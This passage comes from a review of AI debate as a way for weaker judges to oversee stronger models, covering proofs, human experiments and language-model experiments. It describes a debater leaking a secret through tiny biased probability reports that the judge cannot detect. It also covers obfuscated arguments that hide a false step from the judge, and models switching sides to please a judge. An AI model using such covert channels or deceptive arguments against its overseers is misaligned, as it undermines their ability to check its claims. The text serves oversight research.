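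Their proof uses the doubly-efficient protocol. At each of T steps, Alice reports a probability, and Bob can object if it looks wrong. Alice also knows a secret bit, and she shifts every report by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on the bit. If Δ is small enough, an honest Bob almost never objects, because ordinary sampling error could explain the difference. Holland and colleagues proved that Alice's chance of winning then stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation returns "true". They also proved that the information the transcript reveals about the secret grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the transcript reveals nearly all of it.

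The permitted shift Δ is very small, and its limit depends on how strongly small errors in the individual probabilities can affect the final result. If this sensitivity is 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The leak is therefore a concern mainly for very long transcripts, such as those AI agents produce. The result shows that the channel exists, but this work reports no trained model using it.

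Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Bob may also object if Alice's reports over the last W rounds are biased in one direction on average, even when no single report is wrong enough to challenge. An unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts her reports by 1/(d√W) or more, where d is set by the sensitivity, wins less than 1% of the time. A longer window catches smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check, and shifts below the threshold still get through.

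### How damaging the idealization is

These proofs cannot show how well a real debate will go, as critics rightly say. In the worked sum, the outcome depends on whether Bob's accuracy is nearer 90% or 99%, and no theorem gives that number. But theorists have also used idealized models to compare designs. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this line of work, says the aim is to "productively reason about different designs for debate protocols".

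Li and colleagues provide the best example, a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she listed as supporting it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of those at random, even if he doesn't know which ones she misreported. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper could overturn it, and Bob may have to check all 50.

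They describe this fragility with a number ρ, defined so that Bob always has a way of sampling the parts of an argument that gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. ρ is 4 in the two-thirds case and 50 in the close one. In an argument with d levels, Bob's chance of following a lie to the bottom is at least 1/ρᵈ, so he needs on the order of ρᵈ attempts to be fairly sure of catching it. Under their protocol, Alice loses if she relies on a step that is too fragile.

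Li and colleagues then proved that no other protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. In the sum of 1,024 numbers, a total is right only if both halves are right, so ρ is 2, there are ten levels, and the number of checks is on the order of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If Bob cannot recognise a false half himself, debate saves no work over reading the list. Designers now know that new rules alone will not let debate handle long chains of reasoning in which every step must hold. They need debaters who can predict human judgments without asking for them, or some other structure to exploit. They could have done many training runs without learning this, because a failed run does not show whether a better protocol exists.

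Negative results also have limits. Kovařík and Carey's hardest questions may be rare in practice, and a real liar may lack the skill to exploit a weakness that a perfect liar would find. But researchers want debate to work with increasingly capable systems, so they have reason to avoid a protocol that fails against a perfect liar.

Theory can also suggest measurements. Kovařík and Carey showed that in their game, the advantage of speaking last indicates how far a debate may be from the truth. If the range of optimal answers has width δ, the debate's worst-case error is at least δ/2, and the second speaker can gain up to δ by going last. They recommend reversing the order and checking whether the payoffs change, which an experimenter can do with real models without knowing the correct answers.

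Lechner and colleagues have a more basic objection to the 2018 theorem, which treats the AI's advantage over the judge as a matter of computing power. They argue that even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of the problems the theorem covers. When a system appears to do so, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein shapes, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature. If they are right, the theory most relevant to real systems concerns what debaters can learn from a fallible judge, and researchers have only begun to develop it.

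## Evidence from human debaters and human judges

The best precedent for running experiments first predates language models that could hold a serious debate. *Writeup* describes how, in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI had people argue over physics problems in front of judges who did not know the answers. Human experts stood in for very capable AI systems. Rules that made such experts honest might also make AI systems honest. If no rules worked on people, AI systems with superhuman expertise would probably be hard to supervise too.

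### Finding flaws and changing the rules

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need more understanding than calculation. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

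At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare their accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a one-sided explanation. The workers rushed, but the debates were still unreliable when the team switched to bright, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each problem.

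The team then replaced the statistical comparisons with a stricter target. Judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading. The new target was also quicker to measure, so they could change the rules more often. When a debate failed, they worked out exactly why, designed a rule to prevent that failure, and tried again. If a set of rules seemed to work, they planned to test it with harder questions and more devious debaters.

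The first flaw was that dishonest debaters could evade questions. One was asked an awkward question about ice of uneven density, pretended not to understand it, and asked a new question in return. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered. The team therefore made both debaters state a few short claims and object to each other's. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and this repeated until the judge had only a narrow point to decide.

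Narrower claims exposed a problem with ambiguity. In one debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice that remains. But the water spills over only if the displacement of the whole object, including the air, increases, and it does not. Whichever part of the argument the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could switch to the meaning that made that part true.

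The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If its answers vary, the debater can show the judge the contradiction. Human debaters cannot be copied, so they went back and replayed the debate when an answer surprised the other side.

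The idea of cross-examination came partly from theory. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Barnes recalled wanting debaters to commit in advance to every claim they might need, but finding this unworkable. Chelsea Voss, who had studied a similar mechanism in complexity theory, came up with the solution. The team also proved that cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate with perfect players can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions take exponential time to check.

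By the time of a follow-up post, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, the rules also dealt with several other tactics:

- A debater could make claims that were all true but misleading together, leaving the opponent no false claim to attack. The new rules let the opponent dispute which answer the claims supported.
- A debater could keep steering the debate back to the same question. Debaters now had to pay a small part of their score to choose the next topic, which an honest debater would win back by exposing an error.
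- A debater could exaggerate probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar puts it at 99.99%, the liar looks better 98% of the time. The new scoring penalised misplaced confidence so heavily that the accurate figure had the best expected score.

### The flaw they could not fix

Even under the improved rules, a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

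Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 100 steps, all of which must be true for her conclusion to follow. One step is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob is sure that her conclusion is wrong because he has reached the right answer another way, but he thinks any particular step is probably true. If he picks one at random for the judge to examine, there is a 99% chance that it is true and Alice wins. The judge would have to check ten random steps to have a 10% chance of finding the error, and 90 to have a 90% chance.

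Now suppose all 100 of Alice's steps are true and Bob is the liar. He can still say, as before, that there must be a mistake somewhere but he cannot find it. The judge sees almost the same debate in both cases. A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody can point to an error will accept Alice's false one, while a judge who is suspicious of all such arguments will reject her true one.

Alice can build an argument like this without knowing where it goes wrong. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second assertion is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false, and the second counts as true under the rules of logic. She can split each assertion again in the same way, using new statements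 whose truth nobody knows. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, only one of them false.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could write obfuscated arguments in ordinary language for every physics question they had been using. They found no reliable way to tell these from honest arguments, which were also long and depended on every step. They partly wrote out two honest arguments, which already had about 30 statements when less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to favour the honest side.

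Letting Bob argue that the whole approach looks suspicious may not solve this. Even if he is right, his reason may be an intuition gained from solving many physics problems, which he cannot prove to a judge who has solved none. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might still verify arguments too large for a person to follow unaided, but only if those arguments were small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough that the conclusion would be false only if they contained many errors.

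### How strong the precedent is

The team quickly found and fixed one flaw after another until it got stuck on this one. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the project, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the problem "was found first in empirics" and that it is easy to write down a theoretical model of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* offers one such model, in which the natural ways of exploring only part of a very long argument run into obfuscation.

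Theory deserves more credit for identifying the general problem. Barnes and Christiano wrote that Irving and others had raised it several years before, because the original proofs relied on debaters with unlimited computing power. Their new observation, which the proofs could not have supplied, was that a dishonest person arguing in ordinary language could often create the problem deliberately, and that the result was hard to tell from honest play.

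It also rests on informal evidence. On AXRP, Barnes said "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work, and that the team had not robustly shown that the strategy succeeds. They had written some obfuscated arguments, looked them over, and become pessimistic.

Because the debaters were people, their debates cannot show whether a model trained to win would be much better at obfuscation or would never discover it. The experimenters also did not solve the problem after finding it. Barnes came to think that new rules could fix ambiguity but that obfuscation needed a different approach, and Irving said in 2026 that there was still no good solution. Theorists developed later protocols designed to prevent obfuscation, such as prover-estimator debate. The precedent therefore supports testing early and revising often, but the experimenters also reached a point where more rounds of testing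 did not help.

### Debates about stories

Later researchers returned to statistical comparisons. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested short debates on QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues used in their sandwiching experiment. One of their papers, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, states its result in the title. Two-turn debates did not help either.

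A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result on the same kind of question. Nineteen people at NYU, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debating team, acted as both debaters and judges. The debaters, but not the judge, read a science fiction story of about 6,000 words and punctuation marks. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them quoted from the story, and the software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them. After every round the judge gave a probability for each answer, could ask questions, and chose whether to continue for a small points penalty.

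| Judge accuracy (number of sessions) | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 84% (154) | 74% (96) |
| GPT-4 as the expert | 78% (87) | 80% (76) |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Debates were about a third shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Some of the questions were flawed or arguable, and Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%.

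Consultancy went wrong mainly when the consultant was lying. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). It also repeated its own quotations and seldom engaged with its opponent's points.

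Michael and colleagues suggest that as experts become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. The accuracies in the table fit that pattern, but neither GPT-4 result differs significantly from either human result. The comparison was also not fully controlled. Data collection began in February 2023, but the team developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

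In 46% of the wrongly decided debates, the honest debater had missed useful evidence that a stronger debater might have found. But this figure comes from only about two dozen debates, and dishonest debaters would improve too. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be dishonest strategies their debaters never discovered. Barnes's team had found one by looking for ways to break the rules, whereas the NYU debaters were trying to win ordinary debates.

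Several differences could explain why the NYU debates helped when those of 2022 did not. The most obvious is length. Nobody can answer an objection in a single-turn debate, while the NYU debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and could continue for as long as the judge wished. This may matter, since the judge had stopped after one round in a quarter of the wrongly decided NYU debates. NYU judges could also question the debaters about anything still unclear.

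What each side could read also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2022 debates as short and lacking full access to information. In the NYU experiment, by contrast, the debaters had the whole story, while the judge had none of it and could only guess without their help. Almost any honest quotation would help such a judge, so consultancy, where the judge also sees quotations, is a more demanding comparison than the judge's unaided guess. Because the NYU team changed so many features at once, its result does not show which of them made the difference.

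### Judges who already have a view

The NYU judges had no reason to favour either answer before a debate began, but judges of real questions often do. Carro and colleagues designed their October 2026 study around such prior beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Roughly half of the participants in each condition held a false general belief about the subject, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

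Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements for three rounds, with a limit of 100 words per turn. They had no hidden text to quote from, so the design relied on a capability gap. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The five experiments, with 507 participants in total, tested consultancy, debate, debate followed by a question on a related point, debate followed by group discussion, and debate followed by discussion with two AI models.

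In the plain debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). About 21% of the 92 judges switched from the false statement to the true one, and only 4% switched the other way. Consultancy, in which judges heard one advocate, had no such effect. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while the judges' average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The gain from debate is probably smaller than that headline figure. Judges in the two discussion experiments also read a debate and answered again before they talked to anyone. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither change was significant. Combining all three groups gives a gain of about 10 points. The plain debate group happened to start well below chance, which left it more room to improve. Its final accuracy was nine points above that of the consultancy group, but with 92 and 80 people in the two groups, that gap could easily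 be luck. When the final question concerned a related point, accuracy was 58.4%, not reliably better than chance.

Discussion added almost nothing to what people had gained from the debate, but voting looked more promising. Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These groups existed only in the analysis, so the result needs a test with real panels.

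The researchers then gave the same debates to AI judges that were weaker than the debaters.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (plain debate condition) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

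Among these models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and the sharp drop in accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The contrast in the paper's title is about how much the judges improved, not how accurate they were. All five of the larger models ended up much more accurate than the human judges. The relevant facts were probably in their training data, so debates gave them little new information, and a persuasive falsehood could lower their accuracy.

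To make the test fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false general belief. Debate then significantly raised the overall accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. But Claude Sonnet 4 judges given the false belief became slightly less accurate, falling from 13% to 8%, while misinformed people improved from 20% to 44%. However, telling a model to hold a belief is a poor substitute for the model actually holding it. The prompt also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason, and they may have struggled to follow both instructions.

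When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in mixed panels of seven, which were drawn from several models and assigned different personalities. These results give developers little reason to expect that adding more copies of a weak AI judge will strengthen it much.

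AI judges also outperformed human judges on more familiar and contentious subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19. They report that human judges were 70.1% accurate, while models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Experiments on persuasion test whether lying is harder than telling the truth even when nobody answers back, which is a narrower claim than the one debate depends on. Two large studies from 2026 suggest that lying is often no harder under those conditions.

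In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In an experiment with 814 people and the standard version of GPT-4o, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. The sizes of these effects did not differ significantly, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, arguing for the theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while the effect of arguing against it barely changed. This supports debate rules that make some kinds of lie impossible, such as NYU's verified quotations.

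These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate. Participants got something like a refutation only afterwards, when the researchers told them that the model had misled them and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In an experiment with a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. That is encouraging for debate, where an opponent can expose false claims, but a debate judge isn't told who is lying, and the liar can reply.

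*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. Participants discussed five questions, mostly about physics and probability, with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time in the fifth, while one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right did no better. True answers had an advantage only among participants who were already very confident in their own answers.

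This finding raises a question about the NYU debates, because Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after each debate to help them learn from mistakes. As in the sandwiching experiment, that feedback would be missing in real use. Participants in the October 2026 study judged only one debate each, so they couldn't learn this way. They were right far less often than the NYU judges, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to feedback alone.

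## Evidence from prompted language models

Experiments with people are slow, and researchers can run far more debates if language models play every part. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models for their 2024 study at Google DeepMind. In an inference-only experiment, researchers prompt each debater with the rules and the answer it must defend. Another model reads the transcript and picks a winner, and the researchers compare its accuracy with its accuracy under a baseline. They may be able to test a new rule just by editing a prompt.

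### Debates about a hidden story

GPT-4 was a poor debater in the 2023 NYU experiment. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results from a later version, GPT-4-Turbo, on the same kind of story question. Two debaters who had the story argued for three rounds, each writing up to 150 words per round without seeing the other's argument for that round. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and software marked which quotations were genuine. A consultant could write 300 words per turn, so the judge had about the same amount to read in debate and consultancy.

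The researchers also used best-of-N sampling to make the debaters more persuasive without training them. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model, prompted to predict the judge's preferences, picked the most convincing one.

| Judge accuracy | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
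| With the full story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Debate closed about 60% of the performance gap between an AI judge that had no information and one that could read the whole story. The human judges did well even though, unlike the NYU judges, they received no feedback after their initial training.

Khan and colleagues then tested whether debate improves as debaters become more persuasive. They made 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many arguments each could choose from and whether it could revise them after criticism. The debaters played a tournament and were rated by their results, as chess players are. Almost every debater did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. The researchers then had copies of the same model debate each other on a separate set of questions, and the judge was more accurate when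 the debaters had higher ratings.

By contrast, as consultants became more persuasive, those defending wrong answers improved the most, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, so optimisation had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

Julian Michael, who had worked on the NYU experiment, told Quanta Magazine that the team had made models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results". But the quotations may have helped more than the debating. In a further test, AI judges were more accurate when debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue, and least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote. Any use of ordinary language helped the debater on the wrong side. AI judges also did best after one or two rounds. Debate is supposed to let debaters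 refute lies, but in the first round neither has seen the other's argument, so neither can rebut it.

The debaters also often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. They were commercial models trained with RLHF to be honest, among other things. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing the most plausible wrong answers and adjusting the prompts. They were unsure whether debate would work on a model that would readily deceive.

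### Nine tasks at Google DeepMind

Five months later, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result held beyond stories. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, all reduced to a choice between two answers:

- In three tasks the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. These were the story questions, questions about Wikipedia articles, and graduate-level science questions for which the debaters had an expert's explanation of the answer.
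- In five tasks everyone saw the same thing. These covered exam questions, grade-school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, and the same science questions without the explanation.
- One task combined college-level questions with images, which everyone could see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, played the debaters and consultants. Four models served as judges. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy across the tasks. It compared less favourably with having judges answer the question themselves.

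| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, hidden text | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge, the most informative results come from the two judges of intermediate ability, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability to overcome. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro slightly or not at all.

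### Three departures from expectation

In their 2024 overview of DeepMind's safety work, Shah and colleagues identified three ways these results fell short of their expectations.

Judges who heard a debate did much worse than judges who could read the text, although a perfect honest debater would quote whatever passage settles the question. Every judge model in the DeepMind study, even Gemma, was most accurate when it could read the article. Khan and colleagues had found a similar gap with their AI judge, which was 76% accurate with debate and 92.5% accurate with the text. They also read the debates that their human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

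Debate also gave weak judges no clear advantage when nothing was hidden from them, the case closest to real oversight. To find out why judges went wrong, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. The judge's mistakes in the 12 debates about common misconceptions had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited a reading that suited it.

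These mistakes suggest that better judges might learn more from the same debates. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly. Khan and colleagues found some evidence that training models to judge helps. After they trained GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from the NYU debates, it judged about as well as Claude 2.1, a stronger model. This worked only when they trained it to predict the correct answer. Training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it a worse judge.

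The third disappointment was that stronger debaters barely improved the verdicts. For debate to keep up with more capable AI systems, judges should become more accurate as debaters become more skilled. Kenton and colleagues found a modest effect on the tasks with a hidden text and little on the others. Letting Gemini choose the best of four arguments made it more persuasive but did not make the judge significantly more accurate. The rise in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found may therefore be largely specific to story questions. However, the DeepMind ratings came from opening arguments alone, so skilled debaters had no chance to rebut anything.

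Other changes to the set-up made little difference. Judges were no more accurate after three rounds than after one, and seeing examples of correctly judged debates did not significantly help them. Asking judges to reason step by step either had no significant effect or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues called the results weakly promising. They considered the lack of benefit from extra rounds and from best-of-N sampling a mildly bad sign for debate as a training method, but noted that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds better.

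### Who chooses the answer

Debate's advantage over consultancy was the most consistent finding of 2024, but its value depends on whether consultancy is a fair comparison. Because the usual consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, a judge that always believes the consultant will be right on only 50% of questions, however knowledgeable the consultant is. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat, but defended it as a worst case of RLHF, in which human raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

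*Open consultancy* (Roger, March 2024) proposed letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. Roger argued that this can work even with an AI system that may be scheming, if developers train it to be as convincing as possible. A system with that goal has a reason to defend the truth whenever the truth is easier to argue for.

Akbir Khan, the first author of the story experiment, disagreed, arguing that the link between truth and persuasiveness may hold in debate but has no basis in consultancy, where a non-expert hears only one side. Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it, whichever it was. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two and choose one.

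In the DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues tested free choice by first asking Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly. They then kept only the consultancies in which the model happened to be defending that answer, and treated these as free choices. They did the same for debate, calling the debater defending the model's own answer the protagonist.

Judges found consultants about equally convincing whether they had chosen the right or the wrong answer. Judges in debate were somewhat more likely than those in consultancy to reject a correct protagonist, but much more likely to catch a mistaken one. Overall accuracy was higher in open consultancy than in debate on the tasks with a hidden text, and about equal on the rest.

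Debate can catch more errors and still have lower accuracy. Suppose a model chooses the right answer 90% of the time. A judge who always agrees with it is 90% accurate but rewards all its mistakes. If the judge in a debate accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones, accuracy drops to 86%, but only half of the mistakes are rewarded. Training on the first judge's verdicts would reinforce whatever answers the model already gives. Training on the second judge's verdicts would put some pressure on the model to improve, though it would also penalise some correct answers.

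The researchers also corrected their results for open consultancy after Roger's comments under their online summary prompted them to look for bugs. The revised figures showed higher accuracy. Roger was not surprised that judges believed mistaken consultants. Roger saw open consultancy as a way to get a model to reveal what it believes, and did not think it could be expected to catch the model's own errors. Roger was more interested in whether a consultant trained to convince would still defend the answer it believed. The DeepMind data could not settle this, because the model had given its answers to plain questions, with no judge to persuade.

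### Debaters with beliefs of their own

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) came closer to Roger's question by letting models choose a side with a particular judge in mind. They also pointed out that earlier experiments had equated lying with defending a wrong answer. But a debater may believe the wrong answer it defends, in which case it is not lying and may argue just as well as its opponent.

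Four models answered 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Each question was asked five times and again in different words, and only the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers were kept. Each model then read a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own view, and chose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty first might face a judge who favoured vigilante justice.

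The models frequently switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description of the judge. This suggests a risk for any method that lets a system choose its position and rewards it for persuading. However, the questions had no correct answers, and models may behave differently on factual questions.

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, with instructions to be objective. All four models were more persuasive when defending what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared many of the debaters' beliefs. Across repeated debates on the same question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it rated those that went against the debaters'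 beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often in five of the six pairings of models. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference in accuracy between taking turns and writing simultaneously, but their questions had right answers, so speaking last may have had less influence on the outcome. Kovařík and Carey had recommended reversing the order of speakers as a check on a debate. This check is easy to run on prompted models, and here it showed that many verdicts depended on something other than the merits of the two positions.

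### When a critic helps a weak judge

By 2026, researchers were finding clearer benefits from debate on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the kind on which DeepMind had seen little benefit. In May, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported such results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

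Neither side had to defend a claim it thought was false. The baseline was open consultancy, which used the same proposer without a critic, so debate could not outperform it merely because the consultant was forced to lie.

The researchers' main measure was macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. They chose it over plain accuracy because a judge can be accurate by always giving the same verdict. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 60% accurate but catches no errors. Each of the two scores is 2PR/(P + R). For correct solutions, P is the share of the judge's approvals that are right, and R is the share of correct solutions that it approves. For incorrect solutions, P and R are defined the same way using rejections. The judge that approves everything scores 0.75 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect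 ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.38.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from open consultancy to debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
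| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column gives the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself. It points to one of two conditions that Elasky and colleagues think must hold for debate to help, which is that the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarise what each side had said.

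The other condition is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the pairings where debate succeeded, the critic had a lead over a judge who saw only the solution. In the failed pairings, this lead was close to zero or slightly negative. A model's advantage at checking solutions over producing them had seemed an equally plausible measure, but every strong model had that advantage, even in the pairings where debate failed.

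Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Judges made this error less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, but rejected correct solutions at about the same rate. Elasky and colleagues consider wrongful approval the more harmful error in training, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant still produced worse results than debate, so the benefit came from the independent check and not just from the additional text.

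One critique gave almost all the benefit. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening statement, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases in the three successful pairings. Anyone who only wants better verdicts could therefore ask for a single critique, which takes less computation. The small effect of the rebuttals also means the experiment provides little evidence about debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it, where a judge learns from a chain of answers and counter-answers. The critic was also free to agree with the solution, so it was more like a second examiner than an opponent.

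The two conditions fit the results for all five pairings, but that is a small sample, and the pairings that succeeded were also the most capable. The conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The gain also depended on the prompt. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first Qwen pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better in consultancy.

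Debate requires a critic who knows more than the judge, which may help explain why it did so little for most of the well-informed AI judges in the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues. In November 2026, researchers who tried using debate to detect flawed research also found little benefit.

### Cooperation as an alternative

If one independent opinion provides most of the benefit, opposition between the debaters may be unnecessary or even harmful. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol in which the two models try to settle their differences. After each exchange, both look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree, and each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge sees the discussion once they agree or after five turns.

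The researchers took multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests and kept the 620 that exactly one of two strong models answered correctly. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges.

| Method | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

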